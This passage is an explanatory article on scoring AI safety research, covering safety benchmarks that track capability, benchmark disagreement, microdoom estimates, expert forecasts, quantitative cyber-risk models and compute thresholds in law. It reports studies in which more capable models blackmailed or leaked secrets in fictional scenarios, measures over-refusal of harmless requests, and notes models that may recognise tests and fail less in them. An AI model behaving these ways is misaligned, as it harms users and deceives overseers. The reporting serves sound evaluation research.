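| Accurate but overconfident | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Less accurate but well calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |

The overconfident model has a better Brier score than the less accurate model, whose confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration with the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone. Researchers who want to encourage calibration should therefore compare models by calibration error.

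### What a high correlation means

The finding that half the benchmarks track capability depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, because researchers use it to study scalable oversight. GPQA's correlation of 0.78 with capability shows that a model's own score is weak evidence of how well people can supervise it. Ren and colleagues also argue that many oversight methods are repackaged work on capability, but the correlation alone cannot establish this.

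A correlation also doesn't explain why safer models are more capable. Companies that can afford to train the largest models can also afford more safety researchers. If those researchers' work accounts for some of the correlation, subtracting everything that capability predicts will remove that part of their contribution from the safety score.

If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, whether or not safety research caused the improvement. The correlation between safety scores and capability is more useful for deciding what to work on next. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, not on those that developers will solve anyway by training larger models.

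The correlations would have to last to serve that purpose. *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a post by one of the study's authors, cautions that they depend on the choice of capability tests and models, and may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. The post describes them as a practical starting point for funders. The models in the 2024 study are now far behind the best ones, so its numbers are better read as history than as a description of current systems.

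### Progress beyond the trend

The rank correlations apply to benchmarks. To score a single model, one also needs a trend line that predicts its safety from its capability. Suppose that, across many models, the trend is:

predicted safety = 40 + ½ × capability

A developer replaces a model that has a capability of 60 and a safety score of 72 with one that scores 70 and 80:

| | Capability | Predicted safety | Actual safety | Above the trend |
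|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| New model | 70 | 75 | 80 | 5 |
| Change | +10 | +5 | +8 | +3 |

Of the developer's 8-point gain, 5 points are what the trend predicts from the increase in capability. The other 3 are differential safety progress, the improvement in safety beyond what greater capability alone would have brought.

This calculation includes no penalty for the 10-point gain in capability. If the developer had kept capability at 60 and raised safety from 72 to 75, the result would also be 3 points of differential progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer that model, and so would anyone who thinks that faster progress in AI is dangerous. To include the danger, we would have to subtract some number of safety points for each point of capability gained, but nobody knows the right number. If we subtract 0.1, the model that gained 10 points of capability still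 has a net gain of 2 points, and if we subtract 0.5, it has a net loss of 2.

The result also depends on the slope of the trend. If each point of capability predicted 0.8 points of safety instead of 0.5, the full 8-point gain in safety would be expected and differential progress would be zero. Where safety falls as capability rises, as with sycophancy in 2024, a developer can get credit without improving safety. With a slope of −0.5, a model that gains 10 points of capability and stays at 72 for safety has made 5 points of differential progress. The model's users are no safer than before, though preventing the decline may be a real achievement for the developer's safety team.

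### Safety benchmarks that rank models differently

So far we have assumed that there is a single safety score to adjust. In 2026 several groups of researchers tested that assumption.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators meant to test, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks on which the better models had nearly equal scores and four whose results depended too much on how models formatted their answers. Among the remaining 48, they checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order.

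Scores on capability benchmarks mostly correlated, and reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, and in the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A model with a good score on one bias benchmark might rank near the bottom on another. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

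Test format explained some of the disagreement. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two with the same format tended to agree more than two with the same subject. This effect was especially strong when another language model graded free-form answers. Similarly, a benchmark's scores for racial bias agreed more with its own scores for gender bias than with another benchmark's scores for racial bias.

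Some safety benchmarks may measure capability instead of safety. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct response is that the question cannot be answered. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, and that BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models. Ren and colleagues had warned in 2024 that developers, including Google DeepMind, were reporting results from BBQ's unambiguous questions as evidence of safety. Accuracy on those questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

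Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the number of separate qualities behind eight safety benchmarks. They collected answers from 192 models to about 5,000 questions and used a method from educational testing, which allows for some questions being harder or more revealing than others:

chance of a safe answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

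Here *θ* is the model's ability on that benchmark, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Reward models use the same curve to turn scores into preferences. A model whose ability is 1 above the difficulty gives a safe answer 88% of the time when *a* is 2, but 62% when *a* is 0.5.

For the 134 models with complete results, a single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Ren and colleagues' capability component explained about 71% among chat models. The two studies used different statistical methods and models, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but a single number seems to summarise capability much better than safety.

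Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The researchers warn that these names only summarise which benchmarks correlate, and that nobody has shown that the factors predict harm in use.

### Refusing too much and too little

The clearest conflict is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines these harmless requests. Models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to over-refuse more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that two benchmarks for refusing harmful requests had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but that each had a correlation of −0.67 to −0.77 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones.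 Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relationship between the two abilities.

An average safety score can hide a model's refusal of harmless requests. Suppose a model scores 80 on three refusal benchmarks and 80 on a fourth that measures how often it answers harmless requests. Its developer trains it to be more cautious, and the scores become 95, 95, 95 and 50. The average rises from 80 to about 84, although the model now refuses half of the harmless requests. If we weight the two behaviours equally, regardless of how many benchmarks test each, the score falls from 80 to 72.5.

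Adjusting for capability would not solve this problem. If the training left capability unchanged, the full 4-point increase under one weighting would count as differential progress, and so would the full 7.5-point fall under the other. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, any combined score requires choosing how much each kind of mistake matters, and AI researchers have not agreed on weights for refusal and over-refusal.

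Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, as Desai and colleagues say explicitly, because a concept such as bias may have several real dimensions. They draw a comparison with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The total can be useful even if the signs do not rise and fall together. They did not remove general ability from their comparisons, as Ren and colleagues' method would allow, but suggest doing so in future work. Their study therefore doesn't show how well safety benchmarks would agree after an adjustment for capability.

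### Scores that need no judgement

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for agents, AI systems that take actions with software tools. One of them, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each was unsafe. About 52.7% of them were. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines precision (how many of the records a model calls unsafe really are) with recall (how many of the unsafe records it catches):

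F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records is a simple remedy, since it gives the program that always answers "unsafe" a score of 0.5, no better than guessing.

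The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that attempts the task and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of 18 models, got the best score, but it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge. Its good result may be partly due to incompetence, in which case a more capable model with the same tendency to attempt harmful tasks would be more dangerous.

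Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, about a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Many models also come from the same few developers, so the 18 provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Removing a single developer's models moved the final correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which developer was removed.

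The same caution applies to the trend lines needed for a capability adjustment. Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging results on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour. Among 40 models, including the original 21, the correlation was −0.16. The difference may be due to chance, but a developer could still appear to beat the trend in the smaller group and only match it in the larger one.

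Models with similar capability differed in safety depending on who made them. Among developers with at least three models, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in rank that capability did not explain on blackmail and leaking, and more than half on resistance to jailbreaks. This suggests that developers' choices matter, but Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation. Their capability tests measure knowledge, and companies may also differ in how well their agents use tools.

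Newer models provide some evidence that more capable models still aren't automatically safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in people's lives, gave 15 models separate scores for capability and for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. These are only a few comparisons, all on one benchmark.

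### From test results to harm

Even if safety benchmarks agreed with one another, they might not measure harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), classified 210 of them. About 81% test only for kinds of failure that their creators already knew about, and only two were designed in a way that might reveal something entirely unforeseen. About 68% consist of single exchanges with a model, although people often have long conversations with chatbots and agents may take many steps.

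Most of the benchmarks also count failures without measuring their severity. Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A useful instruction for a weapon and a rude remark can therefore each count as one failure.

Yu and colleagues describe these scores as proxies for proxies. Researchers turn a broad idea such as safety into a set of prompts, and then turn the answers into a number. Nobody has shown that the number is proportional to harm, so cutting a toxicity score in half may not halve the harm to users. In the trend calculation above, we treated the difference between 70 and 72 as equal to that between 75 and 77. But unlike tonnes of carbon, points on a safety benchmark may not be equal, because the last few failures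 may be the most dangerous ones.

The questions on a benchmark may also have little to do with what people ask. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. They use published figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. About 0.05% of the real conversations they use concerned self-harm, and 5.93% concerned sexual content. By their formula, the model would give an unsafe answer about self-harm in roughly 1 of every 100,000 queries, and about sexual content in 9 of every 1,000. (The review prints a figure of about 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.)

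So two refusal rates that look fairly close imply exposure rates that differ by a factor of about 800. We can't conclude from this which is worse, because one bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death. The calculation also assumes that real requests are as difficult to handle as those in the test. That assumption might also fail if a model can detect that it is being tested.

### From models to research lines

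A capability adjustment is most useful for checking claims. If a company announces that its new model is more truthful, but the model's score lies on the trend line, the company has shown only that the model is more capable. A score well above the line is better evidence of work on truthfulness, as long as other benchmarks show the same pattern.

Researchers can evaluate a method by applying Hendrycks and Mazeika's test to a single model with and without it. Some methods do well. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. Ren and colleagues worry that people will not keep controlling for capability. In earlier research on how well image models handle damaged pictures, some measures controlled for it, but later researchers gradually went back to measures that didn't.

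A released model combines many lines of research, including its original training, human feedback, filters and perhaps methods that the company has never published. Its position above or below the trend is not enough to tell which of them was responsible. Developers could remove one method at a time and retrain the model, but this would be expensive, and methods can depend on one another. For example, a filter might catch few dangerous answers in a well-trained model but many in a badly trained one.

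OpenAI's use of RLHF on GPT-3 would look almost ideal if researchers scored capability by standard tests of reading and translation, because safety rose while capability fell slightly. But RLHF greatly increased capability as measured by what customers preferred. Even a clean comparison on either measure would miss how much ChatGPT's success sped up the rest of the industry, which is the effect people most disagree about.

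Some research has no suitable score. Ren and colleagues left out work on transparency and on trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. A result there might be valuable without moving any model relative to the trend.

Adjusted scores could also miss the most successful research, because a method that every developer adopts raises the trend. Suppose one company invents a method that adds 6 points to safety at every level of capability. While it is the only user, its models rise 6 points above the trend line. If the company publishes the method and every developer adopts it, the line moves from 40 + ½ × capability to 46 + ½ × capability. Every model is then safer, but the research scores zero because the method no longer lifts any model above the line.

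An analyst could avoid this by keeping the old trend line as a baseline, much as evaluators of solar research imagined the industry without the government's programme. The 6 points would then show up, along with the effect of everything else that developers changed in the same years. The analyst would have to estimate how much of the gain came from this method, and whether somebody else would soon have invented it.

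## Estimated probabilities and expected harm

Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of catastrophe. A more direct way to score research is to ask people to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without it, then take the difference. Every line of research, whether on jailbreaks or bioweapons, would then have a score in the same unit. But the scores would be opinions, at least until someone found a way to check them.

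### Microdooms

The unit is named after the micromort, an older unit for everyday risks. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, coined the term for a one-in-a-million chance of death. *Micromorts* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a figure of 8 micromorts for a hang-gliding flight, or one death in 125,000 flights, which can be checked by counting flights and deaths.

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Nikola Jurkovic used the unit in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) to estimate how much one more safety researcher reduces the risk. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), a researcher had already asked other members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, what they would pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points,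 or 100 microdooms.

One percentage point of extinction risk is 10,000 microdooms. If 1,000 researchers together lower the risk by one point, each averts 10 microdooms on average. With 8 billion people alive, a microdoom is 8,000 expected deaths, so each researcher averts 80,000 expected deaths. The research most likely makes no difference to whether humanity survives, but it has a small chance of saving everyone.

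The result changes a great deal if the research might do harm. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk by one point and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by as much:

expected reduction per researcher = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 microdooms

If the chance of harm is 45%, the expected reduction is 1 microdoom. Someone who knew the exact size of the effect could still have little idea of the score, because the score depends so much on the probability that the effect is good.

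Jurkovic's models, which he calls extremely naive and simple, leave out the possibility of harm. In one of them, each new researcher contributes less than the one before:

reduction from one more researcher = 20% × ln(351 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(100,000)

Here 350 is the number of researchers at the time, 100,000 is an ideal number, and 20% is how much that many would lower the risk. The answer is just under 50 microdooms. The same formula implies that the first 350 researchers had already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, which is a lot to assume. A linear model gives 10 microdooms for the next researcher. A third model, in which a tenth of the researchers do 90% of the good, gives an average of 286, but that average is just an assumed reduction of 10 points divided by 350 people.

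Dividing by the number of researchers also doesn't measure what any one of them added. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests marking down a claimed impact in proportion to the number of people or steps it needed. This prevents several groups from each claiming the whole impact, but it is only a rough correction.

Two funders who disagree about how many people will ever live can still agree that one project averts more microdooms than another, and argue only about the price per microdoom. In the 2021 discussion, the person who asked the question was comfortable with about $1 million. Someone who counted only people then alive, at $5,000 per life, reached $35 million. Another participant, who counted future generations and hardly discounted them, reached an upper limit of $1 trillion. *My cost-effectiveness unit* instead measures the percentage by which a dollar improves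 the whole future, so it also counts improvements to a world that survives.

The funders would also have to agree on a time period. Suppose a project lowers the annual risk by 0.01 percentage points for as long as AI remains dangerous. The project averts about 1,000 microdooms if the danger lasts ten years and almost 10,000 if it lasts a century.

### What experts and forecasters believe

A score in microdooms often depends on how high the risk was to begin with. If a method removes a tenth of the risk, it averts 10,000 microdooms for someone who puts the risk at 10%, but only 100 for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

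People in the field do disagree by that much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several of their estimates, known as p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put his at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers any figure a wild guess and thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as doom, since some estimates refer to extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

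The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried to remove that part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament by giving everyone the same definitions. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. They forecast alone at first and then in teams that mixed the two groups, and the institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

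The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. If both accepted that a method removes a tenth of the risk, the expert would credit it with averting 3,000 microdooms and the superforecaster with averting 380. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of discussion neither side materially changed the other's views.

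By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did, and experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about clean technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of CO2 from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million.

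The experts were less wrong about AI, but that doesn't show that their fears deserve more weight. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and Forecasting Research Institute staff found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk. A person can also be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about how dangerous it will be. The typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

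### Newer surveys

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when the audience of a talk at Harvard was asked a similar question beforehand. People who come to a talk about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the wording of a question can also change the answers substantially.

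The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

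| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. This counts against the view that an early start is safer because it uses up an overhang. But we can't estimate from it how much a few weeks of acceleration would add to the risk, because the two scenarios differ in what AI can do in 2030 as well as in when it arrives.

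*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk, using the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more if nobody acts to reduce the risk. With practical measures, the number of risks at that level falls to five, according to the University of Queensland (2026). These estimates are far higher than the panel's 1% by 2030, but here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

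On a question with a lower threshold for harm, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. If each of Saeri's 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if a single event would count under all 18. The two surveys may therefore be consistent, but only if the 18 risks overlap a great deal.

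### Modelling a cyberattack

Instead of asking for the chance of a catastrophe in one go, analysts can break a harmful event into steps and estimate each one. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has done this for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The basic equation is:

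expected damage per year = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

Analysts first choose a scenario, which consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They then divide the attack into stages that must all succeed, and estimate each stage without AI. Finally, they estimate how much AI would help. With invented numbers for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the calculation might look like this:

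| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of spreading to other computers | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of locking the files and causing a loss | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $33.75 million |

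AI raises only three of the seven inputs, each by half, but total damage more than triples, because 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. Errors multiply in the same way. If every input might be wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about six. If they all point in the same direction, the total will be wrong by a factor of 128.

SaferAI's most thorough estimate concerns ransomware attacks on small companies by attackers in the middle of a five-level scale, which runs from hobbyists to the most important operations of powerful states. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the organisation's own account of the work, the analysts based their figures for attacks without AI on evidence largely from before 2024, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each figure. To represent what AI can do, they chose two benchmarks from more than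 20. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated values such as the chance that a given attacker would complete a given stage with help from an AI system able to solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the truth lay within it. They discussed their disagreements and estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, so SaferAI also tried having language models make the estimates. The models gave probabilities reasonably close to the experts', but more conservative figures for quantities such as the number of attackers.

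The analysts combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which evidence about one changes the estimates of others. A computer drew random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times, which produced a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure. Expected damage and the uncertainty around it both rose with AI capability. The damage estimates depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more like real attacks.

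The model also shows where attackers get stuck. SaferAI measures each stage's share of the total difficulty using logarithms:

share of a stage = log(chance of that stage) ÷ sum of the logs for all stages

In the invented example, gaining administrator rights accounts for 20% of the difficulty without AI and 13% with it, while spreading to other computers rises from 15% to 18% and becomes the harder of the two. SaferAI found the same reversal for the best AI agents of late 2025. A defender could use this to decide which stage to make harder, and a funder to see which kind of defensive research would prevent more damage.

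SaferAI has not yet tested the model against real incidents. The model treats its inputs as independent and assumes that defences stay the same while attackers improve. One critic, commenting on the post, argued that these assumptions leave out what matters most, because profitable attacks attract more attackers and costly ones make companies spend more on defence. He would ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, since they might take such reactions into account. He added that if experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, the model hides their disagreement.

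SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may imagine different scenarios when asked for a total. The team admitted that it hadn't compared the two methods. The critic is probably right that leaving out the defenders' reactions could produce a bad total. But a single total from an expert would not show which stage a new defence affects, and scoring research requires that information.

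Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, have built similar models. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert estimates to convert test results into a risk of attack. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does the same for self-spreading malicious software, and warns that its estimates are highly uncertain because the sample is small and the evidence is fragmentary.

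### Setting a limit

AI companies now mostly set their limits by what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, has used a threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic training who want to create known biological or chemical threats. SaferAI objects that people can interpret such wording differently, and that companies can easily revise it when it becomes inconvenient. A limit on capabilities also can't show whether a safeguard is good enough, because it includes no estimate of the harm that remains with the safeguard in place.

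Companies already have some of what they need to set a numerical limit. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how several firms map the ways AI could lead to a serious cyberattack and design their tests accordingly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Yuan and Murphy, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to turn such maps into risk thresholds, and applies the method to phishing as a case study.

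Suppose a regulator allowed an AI model to add at most $20 million a year to the damage in the ransomware example. The model adds $23.75 million, so the developer couldn't release it as it is. If a safeguard brought the chance of getting into the network back down to 10%, total damage would fall to $22.5 million and the addition to $12.5 million, under the limit. The safeguard's score would be the $11.25 million of damage it prevents each year. Energy analysts can give the same kind of number for a wind farm, but almost every input here is a judgement.

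Someone would still have to choose the limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey in which most national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Better estimates of the risk would not settle how much of it to tolerate, because that is a value judgement.

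### How nuclear engineers calculate rare accidents

Nuclear regulators have used numerical limits for decades. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. In core damage, the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail. Because this is so rare, engineers have to calculate its frequency step by step.

They use two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts with a problem, such as a loss of outside power, and branches according to whether each safety system works. The earlier example, in which a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and suffers core damage once in 100,000 years, is one path through such a tree.

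A fault tree traces a single failure on that path back to its causes, and can be used to calculate probabilities such as the generators' one in 100. Suppose the plant has two generators and each fails to start one time in 20. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 400, or 0.25%. Suppose there is also a 0.75% chance that one cause, such as a flood, disables both, which brings the total to 1%. An engineer who forgot the shared cause would calculate core damage once in 400,000 years instead of once in 100,000. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded backup generators that were each supposed to provide power if another failed.

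The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the commission, was the first to apply these methods to whole reactors. Regulators had argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, until experts recognised in 1966 that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach them. Regulators then had to show that meltdowns were sufficiently unlikely. Rasmussen's team estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years.

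The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the study as too optimistic. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method in 1978 but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Although the study's estimate of total risk was disputed, it had found that small faults of this kind contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

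Engineers can check such calculations by recording how often pumps, valves and generators fail, since plants have thousands of them and test them regularly. They can also study near misses. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators noticed in time, but the lesson didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island. After that accident, the commission began to examine near misses systematically and to estimate how close each had come to core damage.

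Near misses make a rare accident much easier to study. In the example above, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a case of core damage by that path about once in 1,000 years, but a reactor in the fleet would lose outside power and both generators together about once in 20 years. If these power losses happened every five years instead, engineers would know long before a meltdown that something in the calculation was wrong.

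The worldwide record provides a rougher check. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years would imply about two cases of core damage. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged the cores of five reactors. Three of these reactors were at Fukushima and failed because of the same tsunami, so the five cases are weaker evidence about the rate than five separate accidents would be.

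### The checks available for AI

For cyberattacks, researchers have some version of all these checks. They can let an AI system attack a practice network and record how often it completes each stage, though a stage that is hard for attackers this year may be easy next year. SaferAI plans to add such results, along with incident records, to its model. Researchers can also compare predictions with actual losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicts $25 billion if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure for 2026 will be an early test of such forecasts, though many things besides AI affect it.

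For a biological attack, researchers can test individual steps, but they have few past attacks against which to check the overall estimate. Loss of control is the hardest to estimate. Researchers have no agreed event tree for it, so when an AI system misbehaves in a test, they can't calculate how close it came to a catastrophe, as the commission's engineers could for Davis-Besse. A system that recognises tests may also fail much less often in them than in use. SaferAI's team accepts that the comparison with nuclear safety doesn't hold for loss of control, and is trying a more qualitative approach.

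## Counting computing power and incidents

Expert estimates of AI risk depend on judgement. Computing power and the number of times AI has harmed someone are possible alternatives that people can count. A developer can add up the arithmetic that goes into a model, much as a power company adds up its tonnes of CO2, and legislators already use such totals to decide which models to regulate.

### Estimating training computation

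A language model learns from text in short pieces called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. Hence:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

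For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

Developers can also calculate computing power from hardware use, and European Commission (2025) guidelines describe both methods. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example of each. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the formula. Training another model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, or about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half its maximum speed. An outsider with a few of the company's records can check the result, as with emissions from fuel.

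### Thresholds in law

| Law | Operations | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²³ | The Commission treats a model that can generate language, images or video as general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation and copyright |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes a systemic risk, which the provider must assess and reduce |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Developers must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks |
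| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Large developers have similar duties |

The 70-billion-parameter model above would reach 10²⁵ operations if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or expecting to reach it.

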